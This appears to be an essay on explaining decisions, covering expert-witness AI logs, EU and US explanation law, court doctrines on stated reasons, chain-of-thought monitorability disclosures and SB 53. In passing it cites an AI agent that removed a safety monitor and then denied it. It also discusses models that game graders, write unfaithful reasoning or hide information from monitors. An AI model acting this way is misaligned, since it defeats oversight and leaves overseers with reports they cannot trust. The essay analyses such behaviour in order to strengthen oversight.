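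AI has made some human experts easier to check. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom the manufacturer 3M hired as an expert after a fatal explosion in Houston. During pretrial questioning, his side handed over about 350 pages of his conversations with ChatGPT, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 3M 30% of the fault. A finished report on the right standard of care would not show that its author began with that request, so only a record of the process could reveal it. In another case, a federal magistrate judge ordered an expert to hand over her prompts because they were part of her method, though the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

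### Rules that ask more of machines

European data protection law sets special rules for automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*). The GDPR gives no such right when a human makes the decision, although other laws may.

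For years lawyers disagreed about what this meant. Some scholars thought companies only had to describe in advance how a system works in general, while others thought a person could demand the reasons for a decision about her after it was made (Kim and Routledge, 2021, *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*).

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled how much a company must explain about an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that the customer might not be able to pay. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Saying how far different data would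 have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling requires an account that is both faithful and understandable, so that people can use their other rights under Article 22, including the rights to put their case to a human being and to contest the decision. This supports a stricter rule for decisions that no person has considered, but it isn't a claim that machines explain themselves worse than people do. Kim and Routledge argue instead that people agree to let a company use their data without knowing what its algorithms will later do with it, so their consent is incomplete unless the company is ready to explain itself afterwards. That could justify explanations even for people whom the algorithm hasn't harmed.

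Douglas doubts that companies can comply when their models are complex. The usual tools for explaining such models only approximate what the model did, and he thinks they do so less accurately as complexity grows. He would therefore allow fully automated decisions only when the model is simple enough to trace. The court's suggestion of showing how different data would have changed the result is easier to follow, since a company can rerun the credit check with a higher income.

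Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, including some in which a person takes part. The organisation that used the AI must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these uses until as late as December 2027.

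The GDPR and the EU AI Act wouldn't help women at a European breast screening service much. The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions doesn't apply if a radiologist makes the final decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover reading mammograms.

US medical law is closer to the doctor's problem. Some software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device, so it doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. For this they need a justification they can check. If the software recommends a drug and cites the patient's test results and a published guideline, the doctor can look at both, and it doesn't matter what happened inside the program.

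Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, even if it explains its results well. A model that reads mammograms is a medical device, and its maker has to show the FDA evidence that it is safe and works.

US rules for radiologists who read mammograms rely on outcomes. Clinics must follow up with women whose images looked suspicious, compare each radiologist's readings with the laboratory findings, and re-examine earlier images when they learn that a woman they screened has cancer. The rules don't require radiologists to describe how they decided.

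### When courts look behind the stated reason

US law sometimes protects people from having to say how they decided. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents' lawyers questioned him in court about how much of the evidence he had read and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because courts don't question judges about how they reached their decisions and officials deserve the same respect.

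Jurors have similar protection. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give two common reasons: jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones, and endless challenges would overburden the courts. But as Furman notes, the Supreme Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), holding that excluding evidence of a juror's racist statements had violated a defendant's right to a fair trial.

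The exception for officials requires a strong showing of bad faith. The Supreme Court applied it in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that Commerce had looked for another department to request it.

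In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before the Commerce Secretary could have justified adding a citizenship question to the census. It also said that an official may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. But it sent the decision back because it concluded that the stated reason was contrived, and the government dropped the question. Having evidence that could justify the decision was not enough when the official's account of how he reached it was false. The proof came mostly from emails and other records. The Secretary never testified, because the Court had blocked the order for his questioning.

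An overseer could apply the same rule to AI and accept a model's accounts until there are strong signs of bad faith. The agent that removed a safety monitor and denied doing so would then be investigated more closely, while other models would not. But courts presume that officials act honestly partly because elections, oaths and the threat of dismissal restrain them, and none of these restrains a model. A model also needs less protection from investigation, since engineers can examine a copy without affecting how the original makes decisions.

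Company directors may be a better comparison. They have to explain themselves before anyone has evidence against them, because their position lets them gain by misleading shareholders. If training rewarded a model for work that only looked good to its graders, an overseer has a comparable reason to check the model's accounts of its work before there is evidence of wrongdoing. She would be applying the stricter form of a rule that people already face.

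### Disclosures by AI developers

Most of what the public knows about faithful reasoning in the most advanced AI models comes from voluntary reports. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five disclosures that developers should make regularly. They chose the five from 21 candidates, which they scored on criteria such as how informative each would be and whether outsiders could verify it. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish, and gave all three the same marks.

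| Disclosure | What the developer would provide | All three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests of whether the reasoning matches the computation | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring misses | Partial |
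| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

The faithfulness disclosure needs several tests because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. If the model reached its answer first and made up the reasoning afterward, researchers can detect this by planting hints. If the model needs to write something but the words don't reflect its computation, they can alter the text and see whether the answer changes. If the model encodes hidden information in its choice of words, rewording the text should make it perform worse. No developer reports a set of tests that covers all three problems.

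Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting on all five items is feasible, because at least one company has reported something on every item. But their audit gives full marks only for uplift, so it shows only that developers can make a start on the other four. Companies also measure the items differently. Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests, partly because a fixed test is easier to game, but this makes companies harder to compare. Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same two accounts in opposite orders, so a developer could choose the test that gives it the better result.

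Outside access would help with this, since evaluators could run their own tests. Developers gave METR such access in early 2026, when they shared raw chains of thought for a pilot assessment. Davies and Bearman want a future audit to use evaluators who work inside the companies, or an independent verification body.

They hope publicity will also give developers a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI drew a lot of criticism when it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but it released the model anyway.

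OpenAI has since introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The developer of the screening model might argue that it doesn't miss cancers when the referral letter mentions no suspicion, and support this by rerunning a thousand old cases without their letters. The evidence could include a verified process account, but the argument might succeed without one. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an ordinary request for an explanation leaves the overseer to find any fault.

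California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires a developer to test whether a model's accounts of its reasoning are faithful, or to keep its chain of thought readable.

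SB 53 covers one kind of dishonesty by a model. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer can only report deception it notices, and the law doesn't specify how to look for it. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a large developer's framework promised a full set of faithfulness tests on every new model, the developer would have to run them, at least until it published a revised framework with its reasons for the change.
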